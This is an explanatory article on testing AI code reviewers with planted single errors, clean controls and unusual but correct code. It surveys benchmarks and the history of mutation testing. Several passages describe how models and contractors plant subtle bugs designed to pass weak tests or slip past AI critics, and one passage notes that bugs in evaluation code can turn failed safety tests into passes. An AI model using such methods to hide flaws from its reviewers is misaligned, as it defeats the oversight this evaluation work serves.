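# Testing AI code reviewers with planted errors, clean code and unusual but correct code

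## What the three kinds of test item are for

An AI code reviewer is a language model, or a tool built around one, that reads a program and reports whether anything is wrong with it. It receives the code and, usually, a specification of what the code is supposed to do. It returns a verdict, either flagging or passing the code, and often some findings, each of which reports one specific problem. Some reviewers only read what they are given, while others can also open the rest of the project, run commands and write their own tests. Researchers also call them auditors, critics or judges.

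An AI code reviewer can score well for bad reasons. One that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every bug. One that flags whatever differs from the usual solution will also catch many bugs, and it will leave ordinary correct code alone. Evaluators tell these cases apart with three kinds of test item: a correct program with one known error planted in it, the same program without the error, and a correct program that does the same job in an unusual way.

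### Why a reviewer's mistakes matter

At some companies, models now write most of the code. Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Anthropic said in a securities filing that its Claude models accounted for more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. People struggle to read code as fast as models produce it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes human code review as a new bottleneck inside the company, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge.

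Anthropic also found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That figure alone doesn't show how well the reviewer distinguishes bugs from harmless changes, because a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught all of the bugs. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless changes its reviewer would have flagged.

Accepting buggy code and rejecting correct code both do harm. In chip design, as Mahmud (2026) points out in *RTLReviewBench*, the first lets defects get closer to the finished chip, and the second gives engineers so many warnings that they stop reading them. One can't predict which mistake will be more common. Mahmud's twelve reviewers, which judged hardware designs without running them, rejected correct designs 5.5 times as often as they missed bugs. By contrast, in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*,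 Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), two of whom work for a company that makes a review tool, found that Claude 5.5 models often accepted wrong code. They gave the models 90 patches (proposed code changes) to Django, a Python web framework. The wrong patches were plausible, and most had passed a benchmark's tests but failed stronger ones. All nine combinations of model and effort setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. That figure may somewhat overstate the failure, since for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked.

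This code increasingly includes code for safety research. Anthropic's filing lists evaluations and safety audits among the work that Claude automates. In April 2026 the company published a project in which Claude agents designed and ran every experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open safety problem. A bug in an evaluation script is often harder to notice than one in a web service, because it may turn a failed safety test into a pass.

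Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that undetected errors of this sort could add up to a badly misleading safety assessment even if no AI system is attempting sabotage. One of their reasons is that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice, leaving those they are least likely to catch. Another is that models make mistakes unlike human ones. They are mainly concerned with research that lacks clear criteria for success, and they class writing the code for an experiment as a checkable task. But code is also good for testing reviewers because it is checkable, so an evaluator can often establish whether the code is correct.

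*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI reviewer and an AI author share failure modes when they rely on related models or training data. The paper's large collection of real reviews cannot settle the question because it does not record which models were involved or which defects the code actually contained. An evaluator who plants an error knows of at least one defect for certain.

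### One program in three versions

One example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Its specification is the Gregorian rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. In Python, `y % n` gives the remainder when `y` is divided by `n`, and the first line below is the usual way to write the rule.

```
Clean control:              y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
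Single-error item:          y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 200 == 0)
Alternate implementation:   y % (16 if y % 25 == 0 else 4) == 0
```

The first line is also the base program, the correct program from which an evaluator makes the other versions. Unchanged, it serves as a **clean control**, a program with no planted error that the evaluator believes is correct and uses to measure false alarms. The evaluator can be wrong about this. Cuoq (2012), in *Static analysis benchmarks*, reports that a colleague found a definite bug in one of the "good" programs of Verisec, a well-made suite for testing bug-finding tools. The original code had contained two bugs, and people had noticed and fixed only one.

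A **single-error item** is a base program into which the evaluator has planted exactly one known error. Here the evaluator has changed 400 to 200, so the program wrongly accepts 1800 and 2200 as leap years. It is still right for 1900, 2000, 2024 and 2100, the years that most people would think of trying. In any run of 400 consecutive years, it gives the wrong answer for exactly one.

An **alternate implementation** is a correct program that meets the same specification in an unusual way. The third line is hard to recognize as a leap-year test because it contains neither 100 nor 400, but it is correct. If 25 does not divide the year, then neither does 100, so the century exception cannot apply and the rule is just divisibility by 4. If 25 does divide the year, the program tests whether 16 does too. Because 16 and 25 have no common factor, the program in this case accepts exactly the multiples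 of 16 × 25 = 400. The Gregorian rule gives the same result. A multiple of 25 that is also divisible by 4 is a century year, which must be divisible by 400 to be a leap year, and a multiple of 25 that is not divisible by 4 is never a leap year.

Readers can also check the algebra by running the code. Every divisor in the three lines divides 400 evenly, so each program's answers repeat every 400 years, and comparing the programs over 400 consecutive years shows whether they agree for all years. An *oracle* is whatever is used to decide whether code is correct, such as a set of tests, a proof or an expert's judgment. The leap-year example has both a proof and an exhaustive test, which larger programs rarely have.

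The three lines form a *matched set* of versions of one base program that share a specification. If a reviewer passes one version and flags another, the reason cannot be that one task was harder to understand. Mahmud built *RTLReviewBench* on this principle, using 114 pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. The reviewer saw one design from a pair at a time so that it could not find the bug by comparing the two.

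### Four imaginary reviewers

Suppose four reviewers, each with a simple habit, look at the three leap-year programs.

| Reviewer's habit | Single-error item | Clean control | Alternate implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | Flags: right | Flags: wrong | Flags: wrong |
| Passes everything | Passes: wrong | Passes: right | Passes: right |
| Flags departures from the expected form | Flags: right | Passes: right | Flags: wrong |
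| Follows the behaviour | Flags: right | Passes: right | Passes: right |

On single-error items alone, every reviewer except the one that passes everything gets full marks. Adding clean controls identifies the reviewer that flags everything. The reviewer that compares code with an expected form and the reviewer that works out what the code does still get identical results, and a thousand more single-error and clean leap-year programs would not separate them. Only the alternate implementation, which is correct but unusual, shows the difference between them.

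The leap-year test is a case where matching on form would be easy. The usual line appears in so many textbooks and tutorials that a reader can notice a 200 in place of the 400 without thinking about calendars. Some automatic scoring methods match on form by design. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) object that metrics based on similarity to a reference solution misjudge correct code that differs from it, because programmers can implement the same function in different ways. Language models can go wrong in a related way. Mahmud read through the rejections of correct designs and found that some relied on requirements about timing, reset style or coding conventions that the specification had never stated.

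In the table, the reviewer that passes everything is right on two items out of three, while the one that flags everything is right on only one. Overall accuracy on a set like this therefore favors reviewers that flag nothing, so an evaluator has to keep the results for the three columns separate. Real reviewers mix these habits, and when they are tested on many matched sets, each cell of the table becomes a percentage.

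### Missed errors, false alarms and the word "positive"

A *missed error* occurs when a reviewer passes a single-error item. A *false alarm* occurs when it flags a correct item, whether a clean control or an alternate implementation. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of single-error items that the reviewer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct items that it flags. An *operating point* is a detection rate together with the false alarm rate at which the evaluator obtained it. A reviewer that flags everything has rates of 100% and 100%, and one that passes everything has rates of 0% and 0%. *Precision* is the share of a reviewer's flags that identify real errors, and it depends on how much of the reviewed code is faulty.

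The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" vary between papers, because authors differ over which outcome to count as "positive". Mahmud counts buggy code as positive, so an alarm over correct code is a false positive. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, count correct code as positive, so an alarm over correct code is a false negative, and a false positive is a buggy program that the model accepted.

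The choice of positive class also changes what recall means. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions in several fields, also treats correct as positive. For one clinician judging long medical answers, it reports a recall of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.44. The clinician therefore accepted 92% of the correct answers and caught 44% of the flawed ones, but someone who took recall for the detection rate would think the clinician caught 92% of the flawed ones. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by using "false success" for a wrong patch that the reviewer accepts and "false alarm" for a correct one that it rejects.

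### Where the method comes from

Planting errors in programs is a much older practice than language models. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed seeding a program with known errors and using the share that testers found to estimate how many of the program's own errors remained. Later in the decade Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed mutation testing, which runs a program's tests on many copies of the program, each with one small change such as a different operator or constant. If the tests still pass on a changed copy, or mutant, they are probably too weak.

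Mutation testing also revealed a problem that anyone planting errors will meet. Some changes, called *equivalent mutants*, don't alter the program's behaviour. In the leap-year line, changing the 400 to 200 introduces an error, but changing it to 16 has no effect, because any century year divisible by 16 is also divisible by 400. An evaluator who planted the 16 and counted the reviewer's approval as a missed error would be penalising the reviewer for a correct answer.

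Mutation testing did not need correct code in an unusual form, because a test suite runs the program and is unaffected by how the source looks. Appearance can affect tools that read source code, and the closest precedent for testing those is the widely used Juliet suite from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is a collection of small programs for studying static analysers, which search code for flaws without running it. According to NIST's *Juliet Test Suite v1.1 for C Cpp User Guide*, each case targets exactly one type of flaw and typically includes, beside the flawed code, one or more sound constructs that do a similar job. Cases may also contain unrelated flaws, according to the guide, and a small subset has no sound version. NIST fixed about fourteen systematic problems in version 1.3, released in October 2017, and listed known ones that remained.

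Cuoq, who worked on a static analyser, explained why the sound versions matter. The few entries he opened in NIST's larger collection of test programs were all meant to be flawed, and an analyser that always reported an issue would score very well on such a sample. One entry treated a call to `realloc`, a standard C function that resizes a block of memory, as the flaw to find, although nothing in the program marked the memory as holding a secret. Cuoq remarked that the best possible tool for that entry was a text search for the word `realloc`. Such a search works the same way as the form-matching reviewer in the table.

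Researchers working on *scalable oversight* have the same need. They study how people, or weaker models that people trust, can supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for them to check unaided. One proposal has two models debate an answer before a judge, and another has a model write critiques for the judge to read. Recchia and colleagues observe that most experiments have measured only whether the judge reaches the right decision. But a judge can reject a flawed solution because of a mistaken complaint, and a method that produces such verdicts may stop working on harder problems. To check for this, researchers need correct solutions, flawed solutions, and a record of what is wrong with the flawed ones. *FindTheFlaws* provides these in five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Its results support the concern for some models. GPT-4o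 was close to the best models at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but well behind them at identifying the error.

The coding dataset, Python650, shows how much the construction of test items matters. Recchia and colleagues took human solutions to programming-contest problems, had GPT-4 insert a subtle bug in each, and kept the versions that failed the original tests. From these they chose 325 whose bug GPT-4 had missed when asked to judge the code. This makes the flawed half hard, and unfairly hard for GPT-4 and perhaps for closely related models. The correct half consists of human solutions to 325 different problems. The dataset can therefore measure missed errors and false alarms, but because it has no matched sets, a difference in results between the two halves could come partly from the problems. Some of the correct solutions probably look unusual, since contest programmers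 write in many styles, but the labels don't mark which ones.

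## Planting one error and proving that it is an error

Recchia and colleagues checked the bugs in Python650 by running the original tests. A failed test suggests that something in the program is wrong. To score individual reviews, an evaluator also needs to know that nothing else is wrong, that the specification really forbids what the program now does, and that the reviewer can't find the error except by understanding the code. The full procedure has six steps:

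1. Choose a base program whose specification settles the right output for any input a reviewer is likely to raise.
2. Confirm that the base program is correct, using the strongest oracle available. If an error remains in it, a reviewer who reports that error will look mistaken.
3. Plant one change.
4. Find a *witness*, a valid input for which the changed program's output breaks the specification.
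5. Remove any clue to the change other than the behaviour of the code.
6. Record where the error is, how it works, and the witness.

For the leap-year program, where the evaluator changed 400 to 200, the record could look like this:

```
Location:   last comparison in the condition (200 in place of 400)
Mechanism:  accepts century years divisible by 200 but not by 400
Witness:    1800 (specification requires False, program returns True)
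Reach:      one year in every 400
```

The year 1800 is a better witness than 1400. The program wrongly accepts both as leap years, but 1400 was a leap year in the Julian calendar, which Europe used at the time. A reviewer could therefore defend the program's answer for 1400, but not for 1800.

### Why one error and not several

When a program contains one known error, an evaluator can check whether a reviewer's complaint is about that error or something else. If the program contains five errors, a verdict without an explanation doesn't show which of them prompted it.

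Planting one error per item also makes the denominator of the detection rate clear, because a hundred items give a reviewer a hundred chances to find an error. Twenty programs with five errors each contain as many errors, but the five chances within a program are not independent, and a reviewer limited to a few comments might not have enough to report all five.

Errors can also mask each other. Suppose the evaluator changes the 400 in the leap-year program to 200 and also changes the 4 to 16. The program now wrongly rejects many leap years, including 2004 and 2012. But it is right about 1800 again, because 1800 is not divisible by 16. Neither is any other year affected by the first error, so the 200 no longer causes any wrong answers, and a reviewer who ignored it would not have missed anything the program gets wrong.

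In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) encountered the attribution problem on a large scale when they planted bugs in machine-learning projects and asked AI agents to repair them. With one bug per project, restoring the project's test score was equivalent to fixing the bug. With ten, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the score in 64% of projects but fixed every bug in only 14%, because improvements elsewhere could offset the remaining bugs. Repairing code is a different task from reviewing it, but any overall outcome becomes harder to interpret as the number of errors grows.

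One error can require edits in more than one place, so the single-bug versions of Wu and colleagues' 22 projects contain 38 separate blocks of changed lines. *Test vs Mutant* (2026), which uses planted errors to improve test suites, allows only a single one-line change per program, partly because freer edits by a model often fail to compile. It also assumes that tests sensitive to simple errors will detect complex ones, but I know of no reason to extend that assumption to reviewers without evidence.

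Items with a single planted error are clear, but less realistic than real changes. A real change may contain several faults that interact, two edits that are harmless separately but wrong together, or one fault among a lot of unrelated work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) studied review agents on real pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and found that the agents were worse at catching bugs in larger and more mixed changes. A high detection rate on small single-error items therefore doesn't show that a reviewer could cope with a large, mixed change.

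### A wrong program can pass good-looking tests

Suppose the leap-year program comes with tests for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. These include one common year, one ordinary leap year, and a century year of each kind. Each of the program's three comparisons is true for at least one of these years and false for at least one other, so a tool that measures test coverage would find no gap.

The program with the 200 in it passes all four. It still rejects 1900, because dividing 1900 by 200 leaves a remainder of 100, and it accepts 2000, which is a multiple of both 200 and 400. It fails only for years that are 200 more than a multiple of 400. A tester picking years at random would need about 1,200 of them for a 95% chance of hitting one, but any four consecutive century years are certain to include one.

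With a weak oracle like this, an evaluator could accept the faulty program as a correct base program, or discard the error as harmless after planting it.

Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, exploited such gaps deliberately. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems with an average of 7.7 and 3 tests per problem. They gave a model each problem with a correct solution and the tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass every test. They then ran the resulting code on EvalPlus, which has roughly 80 times as many tests for HumanEval and 35 times as many for MBPP. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a bug that passed the original tests and failed the larger set on 87.8% of the HumanEval problems. When it couldn't see the tests, the rate fell to 12.2%, mostly because the original tests caught its bugs. When it could see them and had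 feedback and up to three attempts, the rate rose to 98.2%.

An evaluator can copy this arrangement by showing the planter only the weak tests and checking the result with the strong ones. It also suits reviewers that can run code, since running the project's own tests won't reveal the error.

Even the larger test sets missed bugs. In Gemini's best single-attempt setting, 65 changes across the two collections passed every test. One of the researchers read them all and judged that 49 were real bugs, nine were not errors, and seven depended on cases that the problem statement left open. One of those problems is to write a function that merges three dictionaries, but the statement doesn't specify which value to keep when they share a key. Only one person judged the changes, so the exact split is uncertain, but passing even the larger test sets was clearly poor evidence that a change was harmless.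 *BugGen* (2025) uses the same fact in chip design, where planted bugs that simulation misses reveal gaps in the simulation's checks.

Tests for real software also miss errors. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 AI-written patches that had passed the original tests. One issue required a change in how the Django framework passes a database password to another program. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting other kinds of password, such as a number, into text.

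A test can also be too strict. Some of the tests that Yu and colleagues first generated checked for incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and could have rejected correct patches written differently. They had a model loosen these tests. A failed test therefore proves that a planted error is an error only if the specification requires what the test checks. Otherwise, the item meant to contain one error may be a correct program.

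### Changes that turn out not to be errors

An evaluator can easily plant an equivalent mutant by accident, like the 16 in the leap-year program. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike.

An evaluator who plants errors only has to prove that a change matters, and a single witness is enough to do that. Proving that a change never matters may be impossible. The safest rule is to discard every change that has no known witness, although this also discards real errors that are very hard to trigger. If Kiele and colleagues had relied on EvalPlus alone, they would have discarded those 49 bugs, which may well have been among the most interesting.

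Simple filters save much of the effort. Meta built a tool in which one language model plants privacy faults in the company's code so that another can write tests to catch them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that a quarter of the planted versions that compiled and passed the existing tests were identical to the original code. Meta's researchers read a sample of 381 others and found that 137 were equivalent to the original, in many cases because the model had only added a comment stating that there was a bug. Meta's model for detecting equivalent mutants found only 47% of them, and 79% of the changes it classified as equivalent were correctly classified. When the researchers added two simple steps, removing comments and discarding identical code, those figures rose to 96% and 95%. Most of that gain came from the simple steps, so it is little evidence of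 how well the model understands programs.

Another filter compiles both versions and compares the machine code. If the code is identical, the versions behave alike, but different code doesn't prove that they behave differently. In Python, for instance, this filter wouldn't show that the leap-year mutant is equivalent to the original, because the compiled mutant still contains a 16 where the original has a 400. Running both versions on 400 consecutive years would show whether they behave alike.

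Shu and colleagues tested how well models distinguish equivalent from non-equivalent code, using 3,302 pairs of Java methods and 1,088 pairs in C. They scored each approach by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two classes. Small models they had trained for the task did best, with 86.6% for Java and 91.6% for C. GPT-4, given only instructions, scored 53.6% and 19.4%.

I wouldn't rely much on GPT-4's result now, since the version they used dates from 2023. The trained models' scores may also be too high. The Java pairs come from only 19 programs and the C pairs from 18, and the researchers split the pairs at random, so the models probably saw mutants of the test programs in training. Yu and colleagues instead asked three models separately whether each mutant was equivalent and took the majority answer. Votes like these are useful for deciding which changes a person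 should check, but they can't replace a witness.

### How BuggyMLE separates damage from decoys

In a large project, an evaluator often can't state the right output for a given input. For example, a machine-learning project trains a model and reports a score, and many code changes shift that score slightly or not at all. Wu and colleagues had an AI agent make many changes to a working project at once, so they had to find out which ones caused the damage.

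Their procedure first compares the clean and changed code, and drops any change that the agent reported but never made. Two passes follow:

- The first pass starts from the damaged project and undoes changes cumulatively, beginning with those most likely to matter. After each step it runs the whole project again. It stops when the score returns to its normal range, which gives a set of changes whose removal is enough to restore performance.
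- The second pass starts from the clean project and applies each change alone. If the project crashes or its score falls below the normal range, the change counts as a verified bug. If the score doesn't move, the change is a *decoy*.

The normal range is usually three standard deviations on either side of the clean project's average score, so that random variation between runs doesn't count as damage.

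The second pass is needed because the first stops as soon as the score recovers, and any change it didn't reach might still be harmful. In the leap-year program with two errors, applying only the 200 would expose that error, even though the 16 had hidden it.

Of the 364 changes in the original set for the 22 projects, 97 did no material damage to the test score. Without the check, the answer key would have wrongly listed these changes, more than a quarter of the total, as bugs. The researchers then made easier versions by removing bugs one at a time until ten, five and then one remained. In the hardest version, which has 23 to 60 bugs per project, 1,042 of 1,068 changes did damage when applied alone.

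The method has two weaknesses for testing reviewers. Applying changes one at a time can't detect two that do harm only in combination. The method also judges changes by their effect on a score instead of against a specification. Wu and colleagues count a change as a decoy if it alters only the validation score, which developers use to judge a model before the final test, but a reviewer who reported that the validation code was wrong would have a good case. Some verified bugs are just modelling choices that worked badly on one dataset, and a reviewer could reasonably accept those unless the specification ruled them out. So I think an evaluator should use this kind of ablation to find candidates, check each against the specification, and never assume that a decoy is correct code.

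### Where the errors come from

Automatic *mutation operators* are rules that make small edits, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. They are easy to run and repeatable, and the evaluator knows exactly what each one changed. But most of their output is useless for this purpose. Kiele and colleagues found that mutmut, a standard Python tool, generated 2,841 edited programs, or mutants, on HumanEval. Only 4.4% of them passed the original tests and failed the larger set. Most of the rest failed to run properly or failed the original tests.

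People can plant errors like those they have seen colleagues make, and can explain why each one is an error. OpenAI paid contractors to do this for its code-critic model. Planting errors by hand is slow, and a small group will favour certain kinds of error.

Language models cost less than people and can target a particular gap in the tests, but they tend to plant the same kinds of error. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) found that when an agent was told to plant bugs, most of them either let records get out of sync or altered data that the code should have copied. Using a model also carries the risk, as with GPT-4 and Python650, of selecting errors that are unusually hard for one family of models.

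Reverting a fix brings back a real error, and the fix shows where it was. But records contain only the errors people noticed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* traces human-confirmed bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them. Its best review agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the code was merged, but 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. Bugs that nobody has found may be even harder to catch.

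Real errors can also be laborious to recover. In *From Discussion to Execution*, Ayon, Wardat and Ahmed (2026) tried to rebuild runnable buggy and fixed programs from Stack Overflow questions. Of 3,482 posts, two annotators agreed that 427 were suitable. When two experts judged the programs rebuilt from the first 25 posts, their agreement on the buggy ones was low, so the researchers had to clarify the guidelines before continuing.

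The last source is the genuine failures of AI code generators, such as the patches that Yu and colleagues rejected. These are the errors that a reviewer of AI-written code will actually face. Sonwane and colleagues produced more by asking an agent to add features to existing projects and keeping the cases where it accidentally broke a test. They compared the results with bugs from other sources:

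| Collection | How the bugs arose | Average files changed | Average net lines added | Claude Sonnet 4's repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Real issues | 1.2 | 5.6 | 70.8% |
| R2E-Gym | Reverted commits | 2.6 | 36.0 | 63.5% |
| SWE-smith | Rules, model rewrites and undone pull requests | 1.2 | −3.2 | 65.9% |
| BugInstruct | Agent told to plant a bug | 1.3 | 12.4 | 54.6% |
| FeatAdd | Agent broke something while adding a feature | 4.2 | 415.9 | 41.4% |

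The accidental bugs resembled human ones in their mix of types, but the changes containing them averaged more than 400 lines. An evaluator can't easily show that such a change contains exactly one error, and the evaluator has no correct version that differs only in that error.

One solution is to start with the faulty program, repair it with the smallest possible edit, check the repaired version thoroughly and use that as the base program. The faulty Django patches would suit this well, because the fix is to wrap one value in `str()`. For most purposes I would mix sources and report the results for each separately, so that one source's peculiarities can't determine the overall figure.

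### Clues that give the answer away

A reviewer can find a planted error without understanding the program if the evaluator leaves traces. Comments are the most obvious traces. One that Meta's model inserted began "Introduce a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated". Wu and colleagues' agent added comments defending its changes for 46.9% of the bugs in text projects. Such a comment might persuade a reviewer to accept the error, or might arouse suspicion because the surrounding code has no comments like it. An old comment can also reveal the error if it still mentions 400 after the code has been changed to 200. The simplest remedy is to remove comments from every version in the matched set.

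A file, branch or function name can also reveal the planted error, as `leap_year_buggy.py` does. The flawed functions in the Juliet suite have "bad" in their names, which is convenient for people, but an evaluator has to rename them before showing them to a language model.

A reviewer that can open the whole project may find the clean code in the version history. If the error was planted by reverting a fix, the history may also contain the fix and an explanation of it. An evaluator should therefore supply a fresh copy without the history, the witness test, the planter's notes and scripts, or any cached or compiled files that preserve the earlier version. Wu and colleagues' system removes answer-key files before each repair attempt begins.

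Style is a subtler clue. If a model rewrites a whole function to plant one error, it may also change the spacing, variable names or order of statements, and a reviewer could learn to flag whatever looks rewritten. Running every version through the same code formatter removes some of these differences, and comparing the versions line by line shows whether anything changed besides the error. An evaluator can also train a simple classifier on superficial features such as length and punctuation. If the classifier can distinguish faulty programs from clean ones it hasn't seen before, superficial clues are probably giving away the errors.

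Memorised code is the hardest clue to remove. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) warns that fixed benchmarks built on public code are inherently open to leakage. A model that has seen the original program many times can notice that a line has changed without working out whether the change matters. HumanEval, MBPP, popular open-source projects and the leap-year rule carry this risk. *CodeReviewBench* avoids a fixed set of answers by using developers' responses to reviews on GitHub, but this means the evaluator doesn't know what errors the code contains.

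Private or newly written base programs are safer because the model is less likely to have memorised them. An evaluator who has to use public code can roughly test for memorisation by blanking out the line that will contain the error and asking the model to restore it. If the model reproduces an unusual line exactly, down to arbitrary names and constants, it has probably memorised the program, and the evaluator should choose another.

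## Whether planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones

Harlan Mills's method for estimating how many errors remain in a program, which he described in 1972, depends on planted errors being as hard to catch as real ones. A reviewer that catches 80% of planted errors, for example, would have to catch 80% of real ones too.

Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, explains the method. One member of a test team plants *S* errors in a program, and the others look for whatever errors they can find. Suppose they find *s* of the planted errors and *n* real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, then *s/S* = *n/N*, where *N* is the number of real errors the program contained before testing. Rearranging gives

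```
N = n × S / s
```

Suppose the team plants 20 errors and finds 16 of them, along with 40 real ones. It has found 80% of the planted errors, so it assumes it has also found 80% of the real ones. That gives an estimate of 40 × 20 / 16 = 50 real errors, of which 10 have not been found.

But if the team found only half of the real errors, there were 80 and 40 remain, four times the estimate. The three counts would be the same either way, so the team couldn't notice the mistake.

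The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) compares planting errors in code to tagging fish in order to count them. Wardens tag 1,000 chub and put them back in a lake. If anglers then catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. The tagged chub can't be used to count trout, though, unless trout are just as easy to catch. Wardens could tag some trout instead, but testers can't do the same with real errors, because they can't forget an error once they have found it. An evaluator can, however, give an AI reviewer code with a known real error, and the reviewer has to find it afresh unless the error was in the model's training data. This method is limited to errors that people have managed to find.

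Pfleeger also describes a method that needs no planted errors. Two teams test the same program separately. If one finds 25 errors, the other finds 30, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 25 × 30 / 15 = 50. This method has a similar weakness, since the estimate would still be 50 if the program contained another 30 errors that neither team could find. Two AI reviewers built on related models could easily share such a blind spot.

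Planted errors also vary in how hard they are to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran before it failed. Some planted errors were far harder to find than others, and the programs' own errors varied in the same way. Time to failure measures how hard an error is for tests to find, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a reader to find. For example, random tests are unlikely to trigger the planted leap-year error, but a reader who knows the rule can easily see it.

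### Real bugs and mutants in the same hardware designs

Mahmud compared planted and real errors directly in November 2026, as part of the benchmark of 114 matched pairs of hardware designs. The designs are modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and one module in each pair passes a simulated test that the other fails. In 97 pairs a code-writing model produced the faulty module by mistake, and in the other 17 an engineer put the fault in by hand. The modules are short, between 6 and 134 lines. The twelve reviewers, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, saw one module at a time and could answer "correct" or "buggy", or abstain.

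Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. The share of correct modules they rejected varied far more, from 2% to 59%. Altogether the twelve missed 59 bugs and rejected correct modules 325 times. Five of them show the range:

| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Pairs with both modules judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
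| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

On missed bugs alone, GPT-4.1 looks slightly better than Claude Haiku 5.5, even though it rejected more than half of the correct modules.

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant of the correct module. Twelve reviewers judged each real bug and each mutant, giving 504 verdicts on each kind. They missed the real bug in 28 verdicts (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 (1.8%). The false alarm rates were similar, at 22% and 21%.

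Both runs used the same 42 correct modules, so differences in a reviewer's false alarms between the runs help measure noise. The reviewer o4-mini rejected six of these modules in one run and three in the other. For every reviewer except Llama, the difference between real bugs missed and mutants missed was no more than three. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single reviewer's result, because ten of the twelve reviewers missed more real bugs than mutants. Still, all twelve judged the same 42 real bugs, so a few hard ones could account for many of the 28 misses. These mutants were probably easier to catch, but the threefold difference is a rough figure even for this benchmark.

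Mahmud suggests that a mutant has one visibly wrong symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. Another possible reason is that the reviewers remember the original code from training, since a mutant is published reference code with one change. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Detection also depended on the type of mutant. Reviewers missed ten of the full set of 50 mutants, and six of those ten had the branches of a conditional expression swapped. They caught every mutant with a swapped logical operator. An evaluator could therefore make the same reviewer look better or worse by choosing different types of mutant.

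### Six bugs that were not bugs

Mahmud started with 120 pairs. A check of the supposedly faulty modules whose output differed only slightly from the reference found that six were not faulty. Three had the same logic as the reference but contained an explicit delay, which made their output arrive too late for the simulated test. The other three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation. One of these copied its input to its output and disagreed with the reference on 2 of 100 checks, and all twelve reviewers rightly judged it correct.

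The reviewers accepted these six modules in 59 of 72 verdicts. If the six pairs had been left in, the benchmark would have counted those 59 verdicts as missed bugs, doubling the total from 59 to 118. It would also have falsely suggested that most models miss 30–50% of the bugs from one specially trained code generator. All of those apparent misses came from the three modules with delays.

All six artefacts had been counted as real bugs, which made real bugs look harder to catch than they were. Mutants are less prone to this mistake because they normally keep the timing and starting values of the original module.

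Code labelled correct can also be wrong. All twelve reviewers rejected one such module because its specification included a table requiring an output of 1 where the module gave 0. The module passed its test, and the twelve rejections are counted among the 325 false alarms even though the reviewers had read the specification correctly.

Shen and colleagues point out that if evaluators recheck only the labels a reviewer disputes, any corrections can only raise that reviewer's score. They rechecked the labels of all 90 of their Django patches against written rules. They relabelled eight patches from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. Each of those three failed on an input that the official fix handled but no test had tried.

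### OpenAI's planted bugs were harder than its natural ones

People who plant errors can also make them harder to catch than natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe training CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors could consult an AI critic, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably subtler.

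The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch than errors that ChatGPT had made by itself and a human rater had pointed out. This is the reverse of what Mahmud found with mutants. Selection probably explains much of the difference, because the contractors were looking for bugs that a critic sometimes missed, while ChatGPT's own errors were included only if somebody had already caught them.

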